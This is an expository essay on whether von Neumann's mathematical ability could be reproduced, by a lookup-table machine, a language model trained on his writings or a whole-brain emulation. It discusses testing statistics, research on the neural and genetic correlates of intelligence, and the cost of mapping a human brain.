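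In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), another computer scientist, Stuart Shieber, calculated how long a conversation has to be to settle this. A judge sees only a sample of what a machine can do, so Shieber first considers what a sample can establish. If a machine can respond sensibly in at most half of all possible conversations, and the judge tries 100 of them at random, the chance that it succeeds in more than 75 is below 1 in 500. With 1,000 conversations, the chance that it succeeds in more than 750 is below 1 in 10²⁷. A good score on a random sample is therefore strong evidence of how the machine would do in the conversations the judge didn't try.

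A machine could easily store 1,000 particular conversations, but not half of all possible ones. Shieber assumes, very generously, that the universe could store 10²⁰⁰ bits. At one bit per character, a table of that size could cover conversations of only about log₂ 10²⁰⁰ characters, which he puts at around 670. That is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Even with 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the limit would be only about 4,000 characters, or less than five minutes.

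A later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014), also accounts for the time signals take to travel. If the table is too large, the machine can't fetch a reply before the judge expects one. This lowers the limit to about 27 seconds, however large the universe is. A table filling a sphere a mile in radius, at a more realistic density of one terabit per cubic centimetre, would be enough for less than six seconds of conversation.

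Shieber claims only to have answered Block's objection and allows that some other argument against the test might work. Block had also suggested combining a smaller table with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program, which imitated a psychiatrist by looking for words such as "father". Block thought such a machine might do as well as most people, who get bored and stop listening. McDermott (2014), in *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test*, objects that Block's argument needs a complete table and can't rely on vaguely imagined tricks. A machine also won't prove a new theorem in ergodic theory by using tricks that keep up small talk for an hour.

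So if a machine of reasonable size keeps solving new problems as hard as the ones von Neumann solved, it must be working them out in some way. The problems have to be new because a very small table could hold a few hundred known solutions. This evidence doesn't show which procedure the machine uses, since Block's Martians could pass the same test.

Aaronson mentions the mathematician Gil Kalai's suggestion that a compact program might exist but be impossible to find in any feasible time. If so, people might never write a program as able as von Neumann. They might still get one by copying a brain, since the search has already happened in nature.

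Block himself once doubted whether such a copy would be intelligent. Near the end of his paper, he imagines a computer that predicts everything you would do by calculating the changes in each of your neurons. It solves the same equations repeatedly instead of using an enormous table, but he says it is arguably not intelligent either. Shieber reports that in 2002 Block told him this claim went too far.

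### A model trained on von Neumann's writings

Zanichelli and colleagues use a language model trained on a diary as their example of a simulation. Such a model is small enough to build, but it matches the diarist's outputs only on the kinds of questions the diary covers.

A model trained on von Neumann's papers and letters would probably use his notation and start from axioms, as he liked to do. It could state the minimax theorem, reproduce his proof, and give his opinions on anything he had written about at length.

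A language model trained on von Neumann's writing would be worse at reproducing what he never wrote down. Published proofs normally leave out failed attempts, so the model couldn't reproduce which approaches he tried first for the mean ergodic theorem, and its training data would contain little about how he looked for proofs. It would also be bad at reproducing the gaps in his knowledge. Von Neumann didn't recognise the standard diagram of a torus, but his papers wouldn't record that. A language model needs far more text than one man can write, so its makers would have to train it on other people's writing too. Most of its mathematics would then come from other people, and it would probably recognise the diagram at once.

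If someone asked the model what von Neumann would have thought of a branch of mathematics that began after his death, it would give a plausible answer, but nobody could check whether it was right.

A rough calculation suggests that we could learn little about von Neumann's brain from his writings. If his 150 papers average 20 pages of 3,000 characters, they contain 9 million characters, or about 9 million bits at one bit each. If each of his 10¹⁴ synapses stored just one bit, his brain would have held more than ten million times as much. Even a recording of everything he ever said would fall far short. If he talked for two hours a day for fifty years, at 200 words a minute and five bits a word, his speech would contain about 2 billion bits, less than a 40,000th of what the synapses could store.

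This comparison probably makes the task look harder than it is, since much of the detail in von Neumann's synapses may not have affected anything he would have said. It does suggest that a great many different brains could have produced the same papers, and that some of them might have been as good at mathematics as his.

The model would also have to keep learning. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models partly on how long they can learn, from seconds to years. Von Neumann took up electronic computers in middle age, and a model that stopped learning when its training ended couldn't take up a new field like that.

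### Why the copy need not give the same answers

If von Neumann had lived his life again, he wouldn't have made the same discoveries, because neurons are noisy. Some of the noise comes from ion channels, tiny pores that open and close partly at random to let charged atoms in and out of a neuron. *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) lists this randomness among the many processes that affect how neurons compute. Luck matters too, since he might never have found the second incompleteness theorem if he had missed Gödel's talk in Königsberg.

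Suppose von Neumann could solve 60 per cent of a class of hard problems, given a week for each. We give him 100 of them, then turn back time and give him the same 100 again. His score would typically vary by about √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4), or 5 problems, in either direction. He might solve 56 the first time and 63 the second. If he had a 60 per cent chance on every problem, the two attempts would agree on only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 per cent of them. Requiring closer agreement from a copy would set a standard that von Neumann himself couldn't meet.

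The chances might differ from problem to problem, though. One colleague told Blair that von Neumann solved a problem either right away or not at all. If so, he would solve nearly the same 60 problems each time, and a good copy should solve mostly the same ones. A copy that solved a different 60 might be equally able overall but would be good at different things.

To compare the copy with the original, then, we have to compare how often each succeeds. Suppose the original solves 60 per cent of the problems and the copy only 50 per cent. How many problems does each have to try before we can tell? The usual choice is a test with 5 per cent significance and 80 per cent power. If the two are really equal, it wrongly finds a difference 5 per cent of the time. If their success rates really are 60 and 50 per cent, it detects the difference 80 per cent of the time. The number of problems for each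 solver is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² = 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01 ≈ 385

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution. The first corresponds to a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference when there is none, and the second to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. If the original solves 60 per cent of the problems and the copy solves 55 per cent instead of 50, the difference falls from 10 percentage points to 5, and each solver must attempt about 1,530 problems.

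A test can miss a difference that exists, and it usually will if each solver tries only ten problems. To support a claim of equality, we have to decide beforehand how large a difference to ignore. If both solvers have a true success rate of 60 per cent, each must try about 410 problems to give the test an 80 per cent chance of showing that their rates are within ten percentage points of each other.

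This would be hard to do even with a living mathematician. At one problem a week, 385 problems would take him more than seven years, and he would have changed as a mathematician by the end. We also can't choose the problems to suit the copy. Shieber warns about demonstrations in which the judge asks only about topics that the machine's makers have prepared for. The transcript can look just like one from an honest test, so readers can't tell from it whether the machine has any general ability.

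### Tests for an emulation

Linssen and Koene work at the Carboncopies Foundation for Substrate-Independent Minds, and they assume that whole-brain emulation will succeed. They ask how much detail is worth the extra computation. Someone who builds an emulation has to decide how many pieces to divide each simulated neuron into, how many bits to use for each number, and how much time to let pass between updates. Halving this time step usually doubles the computation. Many computers use 64 bits for a number by default, but some neuron models use eight or fewer.

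They propose using a large set of tests to help make these choices. The tests would measure how closely the emulation matches the original person. Some of them compare activity in the network of neurons, including how often neurons spike, the time between spikes, how their activity is correlated and how they respond to stimuli. These tests can reveal errors caused by the simulation itself. For instance, if the time step is too long, the simulated neurons can start spiking in unison, an effect that gradually disappears as the step gets shorter.

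Other tests measure what the person can do. Many already exist, such as finding a way through a maze, rotating a shape in the mind, or saying whether the current letter in a sequence matches the one three places back. In the Stroop test, people name the colour of the ink in which a word like "red" appears and ignore its meaning. Linssen and Koene would add questions about personal memories and aptitude tests in the person's own field. For von Neumann, that would mean problems about operators on Hilbert space and perhaps memorising a page of the telephone directory.

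The emulation is supposed to get the same scores as the person, even where it could score higher. If the person was dyslexic, the emulation should be too. A copy of von Neumann that recognised the torus diagram would therefore be a slightly less accurate copy. This standard makes sense if the aim is to copy the man, but a machine that only has to equal his ability can be better than him at anything.

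Builders could run the same emulation with different settings and keep the version that needed the least computing power and still matched. But small losses are very hard to detect. Suppose that using fewer bits lowers the success rate on hard problems from 60 to 59 per cent. By the formula above, detecting this reliably would take nearly 38,000 problems for each version. Ten such simplifications could lower the success rate from 60 to 50 per cent, even if each one passed a test of ordinary size. Linssen and Koene also warn that effects too subtle to notice separately could interact strongly.

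The tests of the network might catch some of these losses, since even a short run of a large emulation produces a huge number of spikes to compare. But nobody can yet say in general what a pattern of spikes means, so it would be hard to know which differences mattered. Linssen and Koene accept that there is no standard set of tests or agreed passing score. They think passing even a comprehensive set would be necessary for a faithful emulation but not sufficient. They also suggest testing the emulation soon after it starts running, because living without a biological body might change its personality.

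### Choosing which problems to work on

In nearly all of these tests, someone else chooses the problem. Von Neumann usually had to choose his own problems, and much of his influence probably came from choosing well. When he read Koopman's paper, he saw for himself that there was an important theorem to prove. Later he decided that electronic computers deserved years of his time, when he could have continued in pure mathematics.

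One could try to test this by giving the copy everything that mathematicians had published by 1930 and asking what it would work on next. The copy would have to know nothing about what came later, which rules out any system that has read modern textbooks. Its answer would also be hard to judge, because the judges would probably favour the problems that turned out to be important, and some of those became important partly because von Neumann worked on them. A copy that chose different problems might have started an equally good branch of mathematics that is unknown today.

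There are also too few choices to compare. Even if we count each of von Neumann's 150 papers as a separate choice, reaching 385 would take more than two and a half careers. We could run the copy through 1930 to 1957 a thousand times and see how much its careers varied. But the original had only one career, and we don't know whether it was typical for him or unusually lucky.

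## What distinguishes an exceptional brain, and how exact a copy must be

Something about von Neumann's brain let him do mathematics that his colleagues couldn't, and a copy would have to preserve it. Nobody knows what it was. Researchers have found weak links between brain features and scores on intelligence tests, which measure a much narrower range of abilities than von Neumann's work required. These links still give some idea of which features a copy could get wrong without much harm.

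### Brain size

The oldest idea is that cleverer people have bigger brains. The first study to check this with brain scans, in 1991, found a correlation of 0.51 between brain size and intelligence in 40 college students. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in intelligence that goes along with variation in brain size, about 26 per cent.

Estimates of the correlation between brain volume and IQ shrank as samples grew. In *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022) pooled results from more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24, the same figure Pietschnig had reached with less data in 2015. A correlation of that size leaves about 94 per cent of the variation in IQ scores unexplained. The estimate ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 depending on which studies they included and how they combined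 them, but most reasonable choices put it in the mid-0.20s.

*Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (Nave, Jung and colleagues, 2019) found a correlation of 0.19 between brain volume and cognitive test scores in a single sample of 13,608 British adults. Brain volume explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in scores after adjustment for age, sex, height and ancestry. The test was crude, with 13 questions to answer in two minutes, and correcting for this raises the correlation to about 0.25.

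In their data, an extra 100 cubic centimetres of brain went with a score 0.14 standard deviations higher, or about two points on the usual IQ scale (average 100, standard deviation 15). An IQ of 170 is 70/15 = 4.67 standard deviations above average. If volume were the only cause, someone with that score would need an extra 4.67/0.14 × 100 ≈ 3,300 cubic centimetres of brain, but a whole brain is normally around 1,500. The link also seemed to weaken or disappear among people with very large brains. So von Neumann's brain may have been slightly larger than average, but its size can't have been what made him exceptional.

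### The size and speed of neurons

Living human neurons are hard to get, but surgeons sometimes have to remove healthy tissue to reach a tumour or the source of epileptic seizures deeper in the brain. Goriounova, Heyer and colleagues studied tissue from 46 such patients in Amsterdam who had taken IQ tests shortly before surgery (*Large and fast human pyramidal neurons associate with intelligence*, 2018).

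Researchers traced the dendrites, the branching fibres on which a neuron receives signals, of 72 neurons from 25 patients. Patients with higher IQ scores tended to have longer dendrites. The correlation was 0.51, so dendrite length left about 74 per cent of the variation in scores unexplained. The researchers also measured how steeply the voltage rises at the start of a spike in 129 neurons from 31 patients. The correlation with IQ was 0.41 for the first spike in a burst and 0.46 when the neuron was spiking 20 to 40 times a second, which leaves 83 and 79 per cent of the variation unexplained. Spikes rose more slowly as neurons kept firing. At 20 to 40 spikes a second, they rose at 84 per cent of their initial speed in patients with IQs above 100, but at 74 per cent in the others.

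The two findings may be connected. When the researchers simulated the traced neurons on a computer, those with the longest dendrites could time their spikes to follow inputs that changed 400 to 500 times a second, while smaller ones could follow only about 200 changes a second. If this difference in speed matters for intelligence, a copy that kept all of von Neumann's connections but replaced each neuron with the same standard unit would lose part of what made him clever.

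These figures are too uncertain to rely on, though. With 25 patients, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation of 0.51 runs from about 0.14 to 0.75. Half of the patients supplied at most two traced neurons each, and the highest IQ in the group was 125. The 1991 study of brain size found the same correlation in a small sample, and larger studies later found one half as large. The dendrite study also can't show whether long dendrites make people cleverer or whether thinking hard makes dendrites grow.

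### Networks in brain scans

Perhaps exceptional brains differ in how well their parts are connected. Researchers often measure this with global efficiency. They treat the brain as a network of regions, count the fewest links between each pair of regions, and average the reciprocals of those counts. If three regions are all linked to each other, the efficiency is 1. If they form a chain, the end regions are two links apart, and the efficiency is (1 + 1 + ½)/3 ≈ 0.83.

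An early, widely cited study found shorter paths between brain regions in people with higher IQs, but it had only 19 participants. *Brain Anatomical Network and Intelligence* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2009) mapped nerve fibre bundles in 79 young adults and found higher efficiency in the group that scored high on intelligence tests. *Investigating robust associations between functional connectivity based on graph theory* (Metzen, Stammen and colleagues, 2024) used scans that show which regions tend to be active together, and analysed four separate samples totalling more than 2,000 people. It found no significant link between general intelligence and global efficiency in any sample, and no individual brain region showed a consistent link across the samples.

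Other researchers have had more success with computer programs that look for any pattern of connections that predicts scores. But *Choosing explanation over performance* (Thiele, Faskowitz and colleagues, 2024) points out that most of this work gives little insight into how the brain produces the ability. Someone building a copy therefore couldn't use most of it to decide which connections to protect.

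None of this shows that wiring is unimportant. Each point in these scans is a few millimetres across and contains several hundred thousand neurons, so two brains could look the same in a scan even if those neurons were connected very differently.

### Genes

Twin and sibling studies attribute about 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in general intelligence to genetic differences. Finding the genes has been much harder. *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power* (van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues, October 2026) is the largest search so far, with data on 490,700 people. It found 620 separate places in the genome linked to fluid intelligence scores, but all the common variants together accounted for only 16 per cent of the variation. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’* reports that a combined genetic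 score, used to predict individual ability, explained 12 per cent of the variation in general ability at age 25.

A few studies have looked for genes that are special to very able people. *A genome-wide analysis of putative functional and exonic variation* (Spain, Pedroso and colleagues, 2015) compared 1,409 people from roughly the top 0.03 per cent for intelligence with 3,253 people from the general population. It concentrated on variants that change proteins and found none consistently linked to very high intelligence, though it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting any that explained more than 0.15 per cent of the variation in intelligence.

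Genetic studies suggest that very high ability mostly comes from the same genes as ordinary ability. *A genome-wide association study for extremely high intelligence* (2018) compared 1,238 people from the top 0.03 per cent for intelligence with 8,172 others. The genetic correlation between extremely high intelligence and ordinary IQ was 0.86, where 1 would mean that the genetic influences were the same. *Genetics and intelligence differences* describes a study of 11,000 pairs of twins in which genes mattered about as much for being in the top 15 per cent as for the rest of the range.

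If that is right, von Neumann's brain probably had no special ingredient for a copy to miss. But the top 15 per cent starts at an IQ of only about 115, and even the top 0.03 per cent would include around 100,000 Americans. On a normal curve, the cut-off for that smaller group would be an IQ of about 151. Spain and colleagues put it at 170, while *Fine mapping genetic associations between the HLA region and extremely high intelligence*, which uses the same design and sample, puts it at 147. People like Wigner and Bethe thought that von Neumann stood out even among famous physicists. Nobody could collect enough people like him for a genetic study, so existing studies would have missed a rare combination of genes that matters only at his level.

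Spain and colleagues also found a hint that high ability depends on having few defects. Among the variants with some sign of an effect, fewer rare ones than expected were associated with extremely high intelligence. The researchers suggest that a random change to a finely tuned system is more likely to damage it than to improve it. Errors in copying a brain, like mutations, would probably be harmful more often than helpful.

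### Einstein's brain, and the wrong jar in Göttingen

Another approach is to examine the brains of famous people after they die. According to *Genes, Cells and Brain Areas of Intelligence*, scientists in Europe and Russia began collecting the brains of outstanding scientists and artists in the 1830s, but learned little about talent from them.

The best-known case is Albert Einstein. The pathologist Thomas Harvey removed his brain in 1955, photographed it and cut it into about 240 blocks. It weighed 1,230 grams, rather light for a man. In 1985 Marian Diamond and colleagues compared cell counts in four small areas of his brain with counts from the same areas in 11 other men. Einstein had significantly more glia (cells that support neurons) per neuron in only one of the four areas, in the left parietal lobe.

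If Einstein's brain had been ordinary, the chance of at least one such result in four independent comparisons would have been about 19 per cent (1 − 0.95⁴). The psychologist Terence Hines has criticised this study and later ones for making many comparisons and then emphasising the few that came out unusual. The other men were also about 12 years younger than Einstein on average, and the balance of cells may change with age.

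In 2013 Dean Falk and colleagues described newly available photographs of Einstein's whole brain and compared it with 85 other brains. They reported unusual folding in several regions, including the prefrontal cortex, which people use for planning and reasoning. But every brain is folded differently. If 30 independent features each occur in only 5 per cent of people, an ordinary brain has about a 79 per cent chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of having at least one of them.

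Even a rare feature might have nothing to do with physics. Falk had earlier noticed a knob-shaped fold in the part of Einstein's brain that controlled his left hand. Other researchers had seen the same fold in string players, and Einstein had played the violin since childhood. To connect a feature with scientific ability, researchers would need to compare the brains of many great physicists with those of a similar number of people who had similar lives but weren't great physicists.

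After the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss died in 1855, the anatomist Rudolf Wagner preserved and described his brain. More than 150 years later, Renate Schweizer noticed that scans of the brain in Gauss's jar showed a rare division in one of the main grooves. Wagner's drawings showed this division in the brain of the physician Conrad Heinrich Fuchs. Schweizer and colleagues reported in 2014 that somebody had switched the two brains, probably not long after Wagner's work. Before the switch was discovered, researchers had scanned Fuchs's brain believing it was Gauss's, and had seen nothing in it to suggest otherwise.

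Even if someone found von Neumann's preserved brain, examining it probably wouldn't reveal what made him exceptional. Builders might be able to copy it without knowing that, as long as the copy included enough of everything, but they couldn't safely leave much out.

### What a new brain would inherit

An adult's brain is the result of his genes, chance events during its growth, and his experience since. A copy of von Neumann as he was in 1931 would already speak Hungarian and know about operators on Hilbert space, but someone would have to raise and teach a new brain of the same design. That would take about twenty years at human speed, but the process would only have to succeed once because the brain's owners could then copy the educated version.

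It isn't obvious what "the same design" means, though. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four kinds, so it holds about 6 billion bits. Even at one bit per synapse, a brain would hold about 16,000 times as much. Genes can therefore provide rules for growing a brain but can't specify each connection.

A person who shared only von Neumann's genes would probably be less able than he was. Suppose von Neumann would have scored 170 on an IQ test, which is only a guess. If 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in scores is genetic, we would expect an identical twin raised in an unrelated family to score 60 to 80 per cent as far above average, which gives an IQ of 142 to 156. People with extreme scores have usually been lucky in other ways besides their genes, and the twin would not share that luck. We would expect an ordinary brother to score only 21 to 28 points above average,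 if the effects of genes simply add up. Neither of von Neumann's two younger brothers is remembered as a mathematician.

Software may offer a way around this, by growing many brains from the same genes and picking the best. If 70 per cent of the variation in IQ is genetic, these brains would still differ, with a standard deviation of 15 × √0.3 ≈ 8 points. The best of a thousand would typically be about 27 points above their average of 149, at about 176. The builders would have to raise a thousand simulated children to find out which one was best, and it is doubtful that the IQ scale means anything at that height.

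Genes and learning are also hard to separate. *Genetic contribution to intrinsic functional connectivity underlying general intelligence* used patterns of connectivity in one twin's brain to predict the other twin's intelligence. This worked for identical twins but not for fraternal ones, which suggests that people partly inherit the relevant patterns. But Loughnan, Palmer and colleagues (2023), in *Intelligence Polygenic Score Is More Predictive of Crystallized Measures*, found that a genetic score for intelligence predicted results better on tests that depend on learned knowledge than on other tests. Genes may work partly by making people want to learn or by making learning easier. A new von Neumann might need both the original's appetite for mathematics and teachers who noticed it.

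### Schooling, colleagues and timing

Good teachers alone can't have produced von Neumann, because other boys had them too. Wigner was a year ahead of him at school and also studied mathematics under Rátz. Wigner won a Nobel Prize in physics, but he never thought himself as quick as von Neumann. The school seems to have been good at finding and training very able boys, but it's much less clear that it could have turned an average boy into a Wigner or a von Neumann.

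But von Neumann's work depended heavily on other people. The mean ergodic theorem began with Koopman's paper. When George David Birkhoff, a mathematician at Harvard, heard about von Neumann's proof, he quickly proved a stronger version and published it before von Neumann's appeared. Émile Borel had studied the same kind of games as von Neumann in the early 1920s, but he doubted that the minimax theorem was true in general. Morgenstern brought the questions about economics to their book. In the summer of 1944, Goldstine, then an army officer, happened to meet von Neumann on a railway platform in Aberdeen, Maryland, and told him about the electronic computer that engineers were building in Philadelphia. That meeting led von Neumann into computing.

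Without von Neumann, other people would probably have found many of these results within a few years. That doesn't make him less able, since very few people could have found so many of them in so many fields. If he had been born in 1803 with the same brain, he would have had no Hilbert space, quantum mechanics or vacuum tubes to work with. A perfect copy that woke up today, with no colleagues and an education that stopped in 1957, might produce very little at first, so low early output wouldn't show that the copying had gone wrong.

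### How much error a copy could tolerate

A rough copy might do well on easy problems and badly on hard ones, partly because hard problems often need many more steps. Suppose von Neumann gets each step right 97 per cent of the time and a slightly damaged copy 95 per cent. He would then solve a two-step problem 94 per cent of the time, and the copy 90 per cent. With 20 steps, the rates fall to 54 and 36 per cent, and with 60 steps, to 16 and 5 per cent. Real mathematicians check their work and go back to fix mistakes, which helps, but a small loss would probably still matter most on the hardest problems.

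Nobody has copied a human brain, so there is no direct evidence about how sensitive such ability is to copying errors. The best available guide is how living brains respond to slight disturbances, though applying this to copies is an inference.

Some kinds of thinking seem to be more fragile than others. In 1999 Yvonne Harrison and James Horne kept ten volunteers awake for 36 hours. The volunteers did as well as usual on a test of critical reasoning, but much worse in a realistic marketing game where the situation kept changing, because they stuck to plans that had stopped working. A larger analysis by Julian Lim and David Dinges in 2010 also found that short-term sleep loss had little effect on reasoning accuracy but greatly increased lapses of attention. A copy with a similar fault might pass an exam but be unable to start a new branch of mathematics.

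Low oxygen has a more general effect. In 2017, Terry McMorris and colleagues combined 22 experiments on healthy people and found that low oxygen lowered performance by about half a standard deviation. If the most able people were affected equally, someone with an ability found in one person in 3,300 would drop to a level found in one in 600. They would still be very clever, and most people who met them wouldn't notice anything wrong.

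The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős took amphetamines for years, and his friend Ronald Graham reportedly bet him $500 that he couldn't stop for a month. Erdős won the bet but complained that he'd had no ideas that month. He presumably knew just as much mathematics as he had the month before. This is one man's account, though, and withdrawal from the drug could also explain it.

Brains seem to be much less sensitive to losing cells. In 1997 Bente Pakkenberg and Hans Jørgen Gundersen estimated the number of neurons in the cortex of 94 Danes who had died between the ages of 20 and 90. Men had about 23 billion on average, and people lost about 10 per cent over those 70 years. At that rate, von Neumann would have lost about a billion between the ages of 20 and 53, yet he did important work until he became ill. People with Parkinson's disease have often lost around half of the dopamine-producing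 cells in one part of the brain before they notice trouble moving.

Ageing gives mixed evidence on whether a copy could lack some neurons without losing ability. Average scores on tests of speed and unfamiliar reasoning begin to fall in early adulthood, while vocabulary usually holds up or improves until about 60. Older people can therefore do good work with fewer neurons, but probably by relying more on what they know. The brain also loses neurons gradually and has decades to adapt, whereas a copy missing a billion neurons would have to cope with the whole loss at once.

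One way to reconcile this evidence is to suppose that a tired or oxygen-starved brain has small faults nearly everywhere, whereas dying cells are scattered, so the errors they cause mostly cancel out. If so, leaving out a few per cent of von Neumann's neurons at random might do less harm than making all of his synapses respond a few per cent too weakly. Losing a night's sleep also leaves nearly all of a brain's connections in place, so a copy with a perfect connectome could still think as poorly as a tired person.

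Errors that affect everything may be easier to correct, though. If all the synapses were too weak, the builders could raise one setting and see whether the copy did better on hard problems. If the copying process had instead misread the strength of a tenth of the synapses, each by a different amount, no single setting would correct them all.

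## Measuring a brain well enough to copy it

To copy a brain, builders would first have to measure it, and every kind of measurement misses something. They would need to record the brain's activity during life, preserve the brain after death, slice and photograph it, trace its wiring, work out how each connection behaves, fit a model to the results and check it. Researchers have tried each of these steps on some piece of nervous tissue, but nobody has completed all of them for any animal's whole brain.

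### Recording the living brain

Recordings show how neurons behave, which a map of dead tissue can't show directly. Electrodes can time single spikes to within a thousandth of a second, but one implanted chip usually records at most about 1,000 neurons, and its needles damage the tissue they pass through. The main alternative is to film neurons through a microscope. Researchers genetically alter the neurons to make a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, which happens when it spikes. They have filmed about a million neurons at once in the mouse cortex, but the glow fades slowly, so spikes blur together, and the microscope can image only about a millimetre into the brain.

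Reading all 86 billion neurons in a human brain 200 times a second would take 17.2 trillion measurements a second, according to *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) by Max Schons, a physician who led the project behind the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues. Current methods film a million neurons 20 times a second, which gives 20 million measurements a second and falls short by a factor of 860,000.

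Most recordings of brain activity last minutes or hours. An afternoon's recording of von Neumann might have caught him checking a proof but probably not remembering his childhood in Budapest. It would also have missed most of the hundreds of molecules that modify how neurons respond, because researchers have sensors for only a few of them.

Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to keep the recording of every neuron in a mammal's brain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. If they are right, anyone emulating a person would have to map that person's brain after death and use recordings of other brains to guess how its neurons behaved.

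### Preserving, slicing and imaging

A technician preserves a brain with chemicals that lock its proteins in place, preferably within minutes of the blood supply stopping, because cells soon begin to break down. This ends all electrical activity, which is probably harmless, since surgeons sometimes cool patients until their brains are electrically silent, and the patients still have their memories when they wake up. But many small molecules wash out or move, so researchers can no longer measure how much dopamine was in each part of the tissue.

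A machine then cuts the tissue into slices tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and an electron microscope photographs them. A block one millimetre deep gives about 33,000 slices at 30 nanometres each. The images show the shape of each synapse but don't identify its receptors, the proteins that detect a chemical signal and determine its effect. Stains can pick out one or two kinds of protein per slice, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a LessWrong forum post written with help from a language model.

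Expansion microscopy partly solves this problem. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells it to around 20 times its original width, which makes synapses large enough to see with an ordinary light microscope. Fluorescent dyes can then mark four to six kinds of protein at a time, or about 20 over several rounds. A synapse contains many more kinds, so researchers have to decide which ones matter before the tissue is used up.

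Images of a whole human brain would take up about 1.4 billion terabytes. If each point is 10 nanometres wide, a cubic millimetre contains (10⁵)³ = 10¹⁵ points. A human brain has a volume of about 1.4 million cubic millimetres, so at one byte per point it would need 1.4 × 10²¹ bytes. A map of the wiring would fit in a few thousand terabytes. The builders could delete the images once they had traced the wiring, but only if they were sure they had missed nothing.

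The largest piece of human brain imaged in this much detail is about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, from a study published in 2024. A whole brain is about 1.4 million times larger.

### Tracing the wiring, and what it costs

Software follows each neuron from slice to slice, but it sometimes splits one neuron into several pieces or joins two into one, so people have to check its work. Schons says checking takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly's neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a mouse's. In the human sample, proofreaders have fully corrected only 104 of about 16,000 neurons.

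According to the LessWrong post, proofreading takes 3.5 hours per human neuron. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours, or 150 million years of full-time work. Schons says that PATHFINDER, a program Google released in 2025, reduces human proofreading about 80-fold, which would still leave nearly two million years of work. E11 Bio, a non-profit laboratory, is trying to avoid most of the errors by giving each neuron its own combination of proteins, which show up as a distinctive colour.

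Mapping the first worm cost about $16,500 per neuron. Recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron, and at that price a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion to map. Researchers would have to cut the price to one cent per neuron to map a human brain for about a billion dollars.

Estimates of the cost of mapping a whole brain have changed quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million, proofreading the map would cost another $7–21 billion, and the work could take 17 years. Schons now thinks expansion microscopy, coloured neurons and PATHFINDER could reduce this to about $100 million and five years. He estimates, by simple scaling from the mouse, that the first human map would cost around $100 billion. The LessWrong post suggests an optimised scan might cost only $4 billion, using 16,000 microscopes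 for a year, but it assumes a combination of fast microscopes and finely prepared tissue that nobody has yet achieved.

None of these figures is very reliable, because they all extrapolate from small pieces of tissue. Schons also estimates that the first human emulation could cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive by the late 2040s, with an error of 20 to 50 years on the date. That total is less than his estimate for the map alone, which uses current equipment prices, so he presumably expects prices to keep falling.

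### Why the wiring isn't enough

Even a perfect connectome would not show what each connection does. The transmitter glutamate usually excites neurons in the human brain but often inhibits them in a fly's, because the receptors are different. Some neurons also connect electrically, through tiny channels called gap junctions, which are hard to see in many of the images used to map connections. Neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin spread beyond the synapse and can change how a whole circuit behaves. Glia, which a map of neurons leaves out, also affect synapses.

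Francesco Randi and colleagues tested how much this matters in the worm *C. elegans*, which is a millimetre long and has about 300 neurons. They used light to switch on neurons in the worm's head one after another and filmed how the others responded, measuring 23,433 pairs in all. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, partly because the neurons also released chemicals outside their synapses.

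A map also shows each synapse at only one moment, so it can't show how synapses change as someone learns. The LessWrong post argues that researchers understand fairly well how neurons respond from one moment to the next, but not how synapses change over hours and days. Researchers can watch some synapses in a living mouse for weeks, but the methods that show a synapse in full detail destroy the tissue, so they can be used on each synapse only once. The post suggests that people differ mostly in their wiring and much less in the rules for how it changes, so researchers might have to discover those rules only once. This is plausible, but if von Neumann's synapses changed in an unusual way, a copy with standard rules would keep what he knew but lose some of his ability to learn.

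In *Everything and More* (2022), the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum sees a dilemma in the missing chemistry. Emulation is attractive because the builders could copy the brain's parts and connections and run the copy without understanding how the brain works. If the connectome were enough, this would be a huge but well-defined engineering project. But drugs and hormones change people's moods and behaviour, probably without changing their wiring, so Mandelbaum thinks something finer than the wiring must matter. The finer the detail, the more data and understanding the builders need. If they had to copy the brain molecule by molecule, he thinks the project would be unworkable even in the fairly distant future.

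Mandelbaum also worries that a copy without this chemistry might have no desires. It would then be what he calls a "giant calculator", and nobody would know how to motivate it. Such a copy of von Neumann might be able to follow Koopman's paper but have no desire to read it.

Builders could compromise by mapping the wiring and adding labels for only the most important receptors, which would be much less work than recording every molecule. They wouldn't need to know how much serotonin von Neumann had on a particular day, because he was a good mathematician on most days. They could try different levels and see which worked. But serotonin affects each circuit through the receptors there, so they would need to know where those receptors were, and perhaps where the receptors for dozens of other chemicals were too. Nobody knows how many labels would be enough.

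### Whether memories lie in synapses or inside cells

Most neuroscientists think that long-term memories depend on which neurons are connected and how strongly. In 2015 Akiko Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues trained mice to balance on a rotating rod and then used light to shrink the synapses that had recently grown. The mice got worse at balancing. Shrinking synapses that had grown while the mice learned a different task didn't have this effect, so the memory of how to balance seems to have depended on the particular synapses that grew during the balance training.

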